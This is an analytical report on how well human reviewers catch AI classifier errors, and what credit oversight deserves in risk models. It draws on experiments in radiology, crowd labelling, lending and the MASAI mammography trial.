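Let τ be a party's *capability*, the number of cues it sees times how informative each one is. Its accuracy when working alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a worker with complete correlation neglect, the AI improves on her unaided accuracy only if

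τ(AI) / τ(worker) > (β + 2λ − 2) / β,

and the AI alone is more accurate than the two together if

τ(AI) / τ(worker) > [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ).

The table converts these thresholds into accuracies for a worker who is right 80% of the time on her own.

| Overlap λ | Trust β | AI makes her worse if its accuracy is below | AI alone is best if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | never | 85.8% |
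| 50% | 0.5 | never | 84.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 77.4% | 80.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 74.3% | 80.6% |

When half of the AI's cues are new to the worker, even a poor AI helps a little. When only a tenth are new, the two do better together only within a narrow range of AI quality, and outside that range either the worker or the AI should decide alone. If the worker trusts the AI less, she is less exposed to a weak AI that repeats what she knows, but she also loses more of what a strong one could add. If she allowed for the overlap and weighted both scores correctly, the combined decision would never be worse than hers or the AI's alone, so the losses come from how she combines the evidence.

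Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from 315 crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Those shown GPT-4o's answers reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, assisted workers scored about the same as Llama alone. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Double-counting was not the main problem, since the overlap was small (7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama) and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. Both language models date from 2024, and stronger ones would fall further into the region where the AI does better alone.

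These thresholds concern accuracy, so removing a reviewer because of them would be a mistake. When cancers are rare, calling everyone healthy is very accurate but misses every cancer. Kong and colleagues extend the model to categories that are not equally common. They find that if the pair is no more accurate than one party alone when the categories are equally common, this remains true when one is rare. The result should carry over to expected loss if the worker adjusts her threshold accordingly, since giving each miss 40 times the weight has the same mathematical effect as multiplying the odds of cancer by 40. But the model still gives every miss the same weight, so it doesn't account for misses that are exceptionally bad.

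One lesson from the model is to build AI that detects what people overlook. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for software that draws up a shortlist. In its example, a driver picks the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best. An app that leaves the second-best route off the list lets her choose correctly every time, even though the list wrongly includes the third-best route instead.

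People lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) builds this into its model. If the AI disagrees with a reviewer on 20% of the cases she is confident about, the model assumes that she follows it on only 80% of the cases where she is unsure and needs it. Training the AI only on the cases where she is weak may therefore make her less likely to follow it on those cases.

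### Ten thousand cases

So far c has been a single number. Suppose instead that a classifier processes 10,000 cases and makes 200 errors, of which 190 cost $1,000 each and 10 cost $100,000 each. The reviewer catches 60% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of the severe ones, perhaps because the severe ones involve unusual cases that also misled the classifier. She also wrongly overrides 49 of the 9,800 correct outputs (0.5%), at a cost of $1,000 each.

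| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 190 | 76 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 | 49 |
| **All errors** | **200** | **134** |
| **Total loss** | **$1.190m** | **$1.025m** |
| **Mean of the ten worst cases** | **$100,000** | **$90,100** |

Errors fall by a third, the total loss by 14%, and the mean loss in the ten worst cases by 10%. That mean is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 99.9% level, calculated over individual cases.

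She caught 115 of the 200 errors, a catch rate of 57.5%. A risk model that applied this percentage to the whole loss, in the way the multiplier 1 − ξ·g(ζ) in *Algorithmic Insurance* scales every loss alike, would predict a remaining loss of $0.506 million. The true figure is twice that. Wrong overrides account for only $49,000 of the difference. The rest arises because her catches are worth so little on average. Weighted by cost, her catch rate is 18%, and in general

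cost-weighted catch rate = catch rate + covariance(catch rate, cost) / average cost,

with the covariance taken across the classifier's errors. It is negative here because she is worst at catching the expensive ones. A uniform credit is right for the expected loss only when catch rates are unrelated to cost. If reviewers look harder at high-value cases the covariance could be positive, and the uniform credit would be too small.

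The total is also sensitive to a few bad overrides. A reviewer might clear a payment that the software had correctly flagged as a $100,000 fraud. If two of her 49 wrong overrides cost $100,000 each, the total loss rises to $1.223 million, more than with no review, even though there are still only 134 errors. The mean of the ten worst cases returns to $100,000. The two overrides affect only 0.02% of the 9,800 correct outputs, and an audit that sampled 1,000 of those outputs would miss both about four times in five.

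### One fault, many cases

A low catch rate on severe errors is less alarming if the errors share a cause that someone can find and fix. Suppose a faulty update makes the classifier misread 50 similar cases, one after another, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing each error, independent of the others. The probability that she notices at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If the organisation switches off the update the first time she does, about 9 errors get through on average. Applying the 10% catch rate to all 50 cases, without allowing for the switch-off, would give 45.

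Now suppose that one in ten such faults is obvious to any reviewer, and the other nine leave no sign in anything she looks at. Her catch rate is still 10% on average, but she now has a 90% chance of missing all 50 errors. Reviewing more cases or adding reviewers with the same information doesn't help. The same catch rate can therefore mean that review removes most of the loss from a repeated fault or almost none of it. Even in the good case, the benefit depends on someone recognising a single correction as a sign of a repeated fault and acting on it, which depends on how the organisation handles overrides.

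*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives an example of such a blind spot in AI checkers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A human reviewer who sees only the file could easily have the same trouble noticing missing information.

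### Which cases to send to the reviewer

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates food-assistance payments and includes a blind spot of this kind. The simulation assumes AI can spot a wrongly entered wage, since the payslip is in the file, but not a job the applicant never mentioned. It compares three ways of directing the staff who check cases before payment. They can search the cases that a statistical model ranks as risky, check only the specific discrepancies that AI flags, or check the flags first and then search cases without any.

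At the start, 27 jurisdictions have payment errors of at least 6% of benefits, the level at which a new federal law makes states share the cost. Searching risky cases brings 25 of them below that level, checking flags brings 19, and combining the two brings 26. Where both searching risky cases alone and the combination succeed, searching alone typically takes about seven times as much staff time.

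The simulation varies the AI's detection rate and the reviewers' correction rate separately, which shows why the order of the checks matters. With flags alone, it makes no difference which of the two falls. In the combined design, an error that the AI misses can still come up in the ordinary search, where reviewers have a 50% chance of correcting it. An error that the AI flags and the reviewer fails to correct gets no second look, because flagged cases are not searched again. For a detectable error in a case with no other flags, and with enough staff to search everything, the share left uncorrected works out as follows:

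| | Flags only | Flags, then search |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates 80% | 36% | 26% |
| AI detects 60% | 52% | 32% |
| Reviewers correct 60% | 52% | 42% |

The AI's access to information matters more than its detection rate. Raising detection to 100% for the errors it already has the information to catch brings 21 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold with flags alone. Giving it information about unreported income and similar errors brings all 27 below the threshold, even with detection at 80%.

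All of these rates are assumptions. The simulation also treats detection and correction as independent, so it gives the ordinary search the same 50% success rate on errors the AI missed as on any others. If those errors are harder for people too, the second look helps less. At a 20% success rate, for example, the combined design would leave 32% of errors uncorrected instead of 26%.

The simulation has no wrong overrides either, since a false flag only takes up five minutes of the reviewer's time. This matters little for flagged items, because four in five flags point to a real error. Out of 100 flags, the reviewer fixes 64 errors and could create at most 20. Errors are rarer in the ordinary search. If 5% of the items she searches contain an error and she corrects half of them, she creates as many errors as she fixes once she wrongly overrides 2.6% of the correct items.

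## Controlled experiments on how well reviewers catch errors

Experimenters can measure the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, which the formulas above take as given, because they know the right answer to each case and decide who sees the machine's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which scored people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g gives a difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

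The same combinations beat people alone (g = 0.64). A hospital that tests its radiologists with and without software will therefore often see an improvement, even if the software would have done better unsupervised. Oversight credit depends instead on how the machine with a reviewer compares with the machine alone. Adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone (g = 0.46), so it must have outperformed the AI by more.

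Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, and the interface and participant pool were the same. People who spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own reached 69% with the AI, while people who classified birds with 81% accuracy on their own reached 90%. The bird group must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, because they scored 17 points higher than the AI, which was wrong in 27% of cases. The hotel group must have wrongly overridden at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. A risk model that used the same error reduction for human review in both tasks would be wrong about at least one of them.

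Combinations of people and AI had performance losses in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as reviewers of a classifier do. They had gains in tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), although those gains could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on the assumption in *Algorithmic Insurance*'s general model that a more interpretable classifier benefits more from oversight.

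The pooled studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. AI has improved a lot since then, which presumably moves more tasks into the group where the machine is better alone. The results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular review process.

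### Larger errors, smaller corrections

The findings above concern average performance, but Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, separated large errors from small ones. They asked 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended percentile from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it. Participants did not learn the true results during the task.

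The people who could adjust the recommendations did slightly worse, with predictions that were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the other group. Sele and Chugunova then looked at the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles.

| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of an adjustment, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |
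| Average change, including cases left alone | 7.2 | 5.8 |

The last row multiplies the first two. Even if every adjustment to a large error had gone in the right direction, the adjustments would have reduced errors of 26 percentiles or more by an average of only 5.8 percentiles, or at most 22%. Many adjustments presumably went in the wrong direction.

Participants probably treated large and small errors alike because they had the same information as the model. A student with a strong profile and a poor result produces a large error, and none of the nine facts would reveal it. This doesn't explain why participants adjusted the large errors a little less. The bonus also didn't encourage partial corrections of large errors, because it paid nothing for a prediction more than 25 percentiles off. A participant who cut an error from 45 percentiles to 30 earned no bonus.

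Participants in this experiment predicted numbers, so it doesn't provide a catch rate. They could adjust a number by a few points, while a reviewer of a classifier either changes the category or leaves it. The result is still evidence against assuming that review reduces losses of every size by the same percentage, especially where the reviewer sees only the software's inputs.

When participants adjusted a recommendation, they also moved it about 0.9 percentiles further if it came from a person than if it came from the model, although the two recommendations were almost identical. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they attributed at random to an AI or a person. When that mark was too harsh, the experts' final marks were 22% further from the right one if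 the original was attributed to an AI rather than a person. When it was too lenient, the attribution made no clear difference. Reviewers may therefore be less likely to correct a machine's unfair refusal than a colleague's.

### Evidence that radiologists discount and then double-count

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, judged against a standard set by five senior chest radiologists.

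Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, because radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, by contrast, improved accuracy by about 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists give each source:

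log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds).

The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, and the AI's evidence favours disease by ten to one. If the two sources were independent, the correct probability would be 53%, but the formula gives about 21%.

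Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, since a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The harm comes from correlation neglect, which means the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own even though both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose she sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI reports 30% from the same shadow. If only 10% of patients have the disease, 30% looks like further evidence for it, and she raises her estimate. But if the AI usually reports 60% for films like this one, its 30% is evidence against the disease, and she should have lowered her estimate. In cases where the estimated model predicts this kind of error, seeing the AI's estimate increased the average distance from the correct answer by 0.042, compared with an overall average distance of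 0.22.

A service that sends a radiologist only the cases the classifier is unsure about might do better to hide the AI's estimate from her, because those are the cases where showing the estimate did harm. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their data, in which the best arrangement gives most cases to the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

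However, the five senior radiologists set the standard of correctness, so the experiment counted any mistake they shared with the participants as a right answer. The results held up under several other ways of setting the standard, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

### Deliberately wrong readings

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when an AI gives radiologists wrong suggestions. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI system would suggest a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. No such system existed, and the experimenters chose the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

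*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly after right and wrong suggestions. The catch rate is the share they rated correctly after a wrong suggestion, and the wrong-override rate is the share they rated incorrectly after a right one. The last column shows the result of the break-even formula from the previous section.

| Reader's experience | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Review reduces errors only if the machine errs more than |
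|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% of the time |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

The most experienced readers caught errors at more than twice the rate of the least experienced, but still missed over half of them. The break-even figures look worse than they are, because BI-RADS has several grades and some of the wrong overrides may have been harmless changes of one grade. The catch rates may also be unusual, because readers saw ten correct suggestions in a row and then errors in nearly a third of cases, a pattern they would not see with a working product.

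In a newer experiment, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when readers used the AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published the study in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises it.

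The drop leaves the readers with 55% of their unaided catch rate. Shi and colleagues' crowd workers kept 56% of theirs with the Sonnet model's help. These two comparisons suggest that a catch rate measured in unaided reading can be nearly twice the rate in actual use, though they are too small and their tasks too different to establish a fixed ratio.

AI support can still help overall. The Radiological Society of North America reports a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women more accurately with AI than without it, and spent longer on regions that contained real lesions. The AI's marks may draw attention away from lesions it missed, but they also draw attention to those it found, which are usually the majority.

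Experience seems to protect reviewers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without the AI. A false mark is easier to catch than a missed lesion because it shows the reviewer where to look.

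Recchia and colleagues tried to help reviewers catch more errors by changing what they see. Their 192 participants judged answers from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model that was right on 75% of the questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. It could still be worthwhile for an organisation worried about tail risk if the extra errors on the other questions do little harm. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online, and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

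### When labellers all miss the same way

Errors were frequent in all of these experiments. A good classifier seldom makes errors, and reviewers are more likely to miss errors when they are rare. This tendency, called the *prevalence effect*, appears in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined whether using several reviewers can make up for people's tendency to miss rare cases. They began with older data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When only 10% of the images showed blast cells, and the students knew this, they missed 51% of the blast cells. Taking a majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate further.

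Majority voting reduces errors when each person is usually right. If seven people each independently miss a cell 20% of the time, the majority misses it about 3% of the time. If each misses it 51% of the time, the majority is more likely to miss it than any one member. Voting also cannot correct a bias that everyone shares, and the students' errors all leaned towards "not cancer".

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One image in three had a known answer, much like a seeded error, which users saw after responding. Blast cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others. They always made up 20% of the unlabelled images.

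When blast cells made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users who answered yes or no missed between 35% and 40% of the blast cells, and a vote of nine still missed 28%. The vote would have missed between 17% and 27% if users' misses had been independent and equally likely on every image. When the feedback share was 50%, users missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, although the images to be labelled were the same.

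The feedback images also determined who won the prizes, so the change affected users' incentives as well as what they expected to see. A user scored on accuracy should say "blast" only if she thinks it more likely than not. She will then miss many of the rare cells, as a classifier does when its threshold is set to maximise accuracy. Some apparent failures of perception may therefore be sensible responses to the wrong scoring rule, which an organisation can change.

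A single correction can remove much of a bias that reviewers share. Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues adjusted each user's probabilities using the feedback images, then averaged nine people's answers for each cell. In one example, about three quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous, but a 50% cut-off would dismiss all of them. A second adjustment, also based on the feedback images, raised the group averages. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

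Without such a correction, a classifier trained on the reviewers' labels can repeat their misses. Epping and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on the yes-or-no labels, and it missed 24% of the blast cells in new images. An organisation that retrains its software on reviewers' decisions could pass on their misses in the same way.

Incentives make rare errors even harder to find. The business scholar Gérard Cachon argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that as AI improves, careful inspection is less likely to find an error, and the firm has to pay more for that inspection.

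### AI help that made errors less alike

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that showing everyone the same AI output made their errors less alike. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 336 medical trainees learned to diagnose lung cancer and then classified 30 CT scans, half of them malignant. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI help in training, during the task, in both or in neither. They then calculated how well committees of three trainees would have done by majority vote, both with their actual errors and if those errors had been independent.

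| AI help | One trainee's accuracy | Committee | Committee, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During the task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Shared errors lowered the unaided committees' accuracy by 5.1 points, but the loss was only 2.3 points when the AI was available during the task. This is plausibly because most of the unaided trainees misread the same misleading scans, and the AI, which was right on 25 of the 30, corrected many of these errors. The remaining errors varied more from trainee to trainee. When the AI helped only in training, the loss was 6.4 points, slightly more than with no AI, perhaps because everyone had learned from the same examples. An AI that was wrong on the scans that people tend to misread would presumably have increased the loss, whether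 it was used in training or during the task.

These figures describe overlap between trainees, but oversight credit depends on overlap between the reviewer and the machine, which the experiment also has data on. Trainees who had help during the task rejected the AI's answer 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. That catch rate is far higher than the one Dratsch and colleagues found, but it is based on only five scans that the AI got wrong. The trainees therefore fixed errors on 11% of all scans and introduced errors on 19%. The AI alone scored 83.3%, better than the trainees in any of the four groups.

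Help during the task improved overall accuracy but increased missed cancers, the more serious kind of error. Trainees who had this help raised about 2.9 false alarms each, compared with 6.5 for trainees who had no help, but they missed about 4.4 of the 15 cancers instead of 3.2. If a missed cancer is more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm, the help did net harm. Trainees who had help in both phases showed no significant change in the share of cancers they found.

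In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave 80 trainees the AI for the first 15 scans and then took it away. On the remaining scans, these trainees were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had help. They also found more of the cancers, so they had learned something from working with the AI, at least over 15 scans.

### Reviewers and a biased recommender

A biased classifier is a common-cause failure because it pushes many decisions in the same direction. In an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers would resist one. They asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and the two groups followed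 the advice equally often.

If a reviewer overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, her catch rate equals her wrong-override rate. By the formula in the previous section, she reduces the error rate only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. The experiment doesn't measure these rates directly, because a discriminatory system still gives good advice on many applicants. But it suggests that the professionals weren't overriding the system in response to its discrimination. They may have had no way to see it, since this kind of bias often shows only across many decisions and reviewers usually look at one at a time.

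The professionals also had their own biases. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. An organisation with fair software can therefore still make biased decisions if reviewers override it according to their own preferences.

### Frequent errors and small stakes

Agarwal and colleagues can attribute the worse readings to the AI's uncertain estimates because random assignment determined who saw them. Chen's team has a weaker case for causation because every reader worked first without AI and then with it. But the rates in both studies come from conditions that differ from ordinary work.

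The largest difference between these experiments and routine review is how often the machine is wrong. It was wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 47% in the eye-tracking study and 17% of the lung scans. In the PRAIM screening study, radiologists found about one cancer per 7,700 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. The prevalence effect implies that experiments overstate the share of errors reviewers catch when errors are this rare. Consistent with this, the radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a larger share of cancers in the cancer-rich test set than in ordinary screening.

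Experimenters use so many errors because studying them at their natural rate would take too many readings. If a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 cases, reviewers have to read about 40,000 cases to see 40 errors, and 40 errors are enough to estimate a 50% catch rate only to within about 15 percentage points either way. At the $7.50 to $13 per reading that Agarwal and colleagues paid, those readings would cost $300,000 to $520,000. If one error in 100 is severe, reviewers would have to read 4 million cases to see 40 severe errors.

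It is harder to tell which way the low stakes bias the results. The best trainees in the lung cancer experiment won about $29, and nobody in any of these experiments could harm a patient or refuse a real loan. People might take more care when the consequences are real. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did about as well as those who had originally read the same films for actual patients, and the chance of a $120 bonus made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain their results, at least on ordinary cases.

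For tail risk, the more serious gap is that these experiments seldom record how much harm an error would have caused. Sele and Chugunova did measure how far off each recommendation was, but the others mostly counted every missed cancer or bad loan decision equally, so we can't tell from their results whether reviewers are better or worse at catching the more harmful errors.

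## Randomised trials in screening, lending and child protection

In randomised trials of working services, machine errors occur at their natural rate and a mistake can harm a real patient, borrower or child. But most of these trials compare people with and without a machine's help, and working out how much credit human oversight deserves requires comparing the machine with and without a reviewer.

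### How MASAI divided the reading

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier, randomly assigned women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.
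2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which they had instructions to switch on only after reading the images.
4. The most suspicious 1% carried an extra label. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
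5. Radiologists could also refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the prevalence effect by showing radiologists the score first. They wanted radiologists to miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. But if the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the examination, and she has already seen a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely.

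The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765). This 29% rise in the detection rate is unusually large. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, reading with AI found about as many cancers as double reading.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

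A higher detection rate doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, and the next screening round might have found others in time.

Interval cancers are closer to the harmful tail of outcomes, because they are diagnosed after a clear screening result and tend to be larger. In MASAI's control group, 52% of interval cancers were over 20 mm, compared with 18% of cancers found at screening. Not all are reading errors, since some tumours grow quickly and may not have been visible at screening.

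Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers in January 2026. The counts in the second row follow from their rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers over 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

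Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. A press summary on the news site ecancer nevertheless says that it lowers diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

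The absolute difference reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* works out at 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, with a range from 70 fewer to 28 more. At the average cost of $50,000 per missed cancer assumed earlier, AI could save up to $3.5 million or add up to $1.4 million in costs. An insurer would have good reason to accept the new procedure but little reason to offer a discount.

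The evidence is weaker for rarer, more serious outcomes. For interval cancers over 20 mm, the same kind of calculation gives a range from 48% fewer with AI to 21% more, which would narrowly fail a 20% margin. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

The detection rate would have been a poor guide to these results. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. They also found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely to appear between screenings. That difference could easily be chance. If it were real, it would mean that radiologists and the AI tend to miss the same kind of cancer, which the overall detection rate hides.

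### AI alone and AI with a reader

MASAI shows that software can take over most of the second reader's work. Because no group relied on AI alone, the trial couldn't measure how much the remaining reader adds.

Despite their instructions, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose examinations had the extra label, overriding the software about 400 times. Recalling all of these women could have added up to 400 recalls to the group's 1,110. So the radiologists probably prevented many false alarms, but we can't tell from this how many of the software's missed cancers they caught.

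An older Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD (2023), came closer to making the missing comparison. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the same examinations from about 55,600 women. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. AuntMinnie reports that AI alone was also on par with two radiologists, but "alone" refers only to the first reading. Any examination the AI flagged still went to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, so only the AI's negatives went unchecked.

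The best data here on the negatives come from Norway. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* evaluates software on past examinations that two radiologists had read without it. The paper's counts allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, depending on which examinations the software would have passed as normal.

| | All but the most suspicious 3% | Only the least suspicious 70% |
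|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software would miss | 2,574 | 732 |
| Of these, found by the radiologists | 1,106 | 107 |
| Catch rate | 43% | 15% |

If the software alone had recalled the top 3%, it would have missed 1,106 cancers that the radiologists found and flagged 344 that they missed. The radiologists add a lot here, but much less where the software is most confident that a woman is healthy. There they double-read about 6,700 examinations for each cancer they found. Both radiologists gave more than 2 points out of 5 for suspicion to only 12 of the 107 cancers, so a single reader might well have missed some of the others.

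These catch rates could be too high for a live service, because the radiologists had not seen a reassuring score. In the experiments described above, seeing the machine's answer cut the catch rate by nearly half. But some of the interval cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, and counting those as misses understates how well the radiologists did.

Better software may reduce what a reviewer adds without reducing the errors that both miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a screening system on past examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

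A trial of medical diagnosis, which used written cases instead of live patients, also tested the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Having a physician make the final diagnosis therefore lowered the average score by 16 points.

### Human and machine underwriters

*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, compared human underwriters with an algorithm in a randomised experiment in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their results got much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

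The experiment tested people as a replacement for the algorithm, so it doesn't provide a catch rate. An underwriter who does worse overall could still spot some of the algorithm's mistakes. But the result is a bad sign for the common policy of automating easy loans and sending difficult ones to a person, because these underwriters were weakest compared with the algorithm on difficult loans. A reviewer of such loans would need to override the algorithm selectively, for example when she knows something about the borrower that isn't in the data.

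The gap was also wider at approval cut-offs with a high potential for agency conflict, where the underwriter's interests may differ from the lender's. An underwriter who earns a bonus for each approved loan has a reason to approve a borrower just below the cut-off. She would have the same reason to override an algorithm if she reviewed its decisions under the same bonus. The lender might solve this by changing the bonus, but more training wouldn't solve it.

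Default rates also illustrate the problem with ξ, the ratio of machine to human tail risk in the insurance model. If tail losses were proportional to defaults, ξ would be about 0.93, and the formula would imply that full review removes 93% of the tail risk. Nothing in the experiment supports such a figure. A lender also cannot learn much from comparing average default rates about its worst years, when many borrowers default together, as lenders feared they would during the pandemic.

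### A risk score for child protection teams

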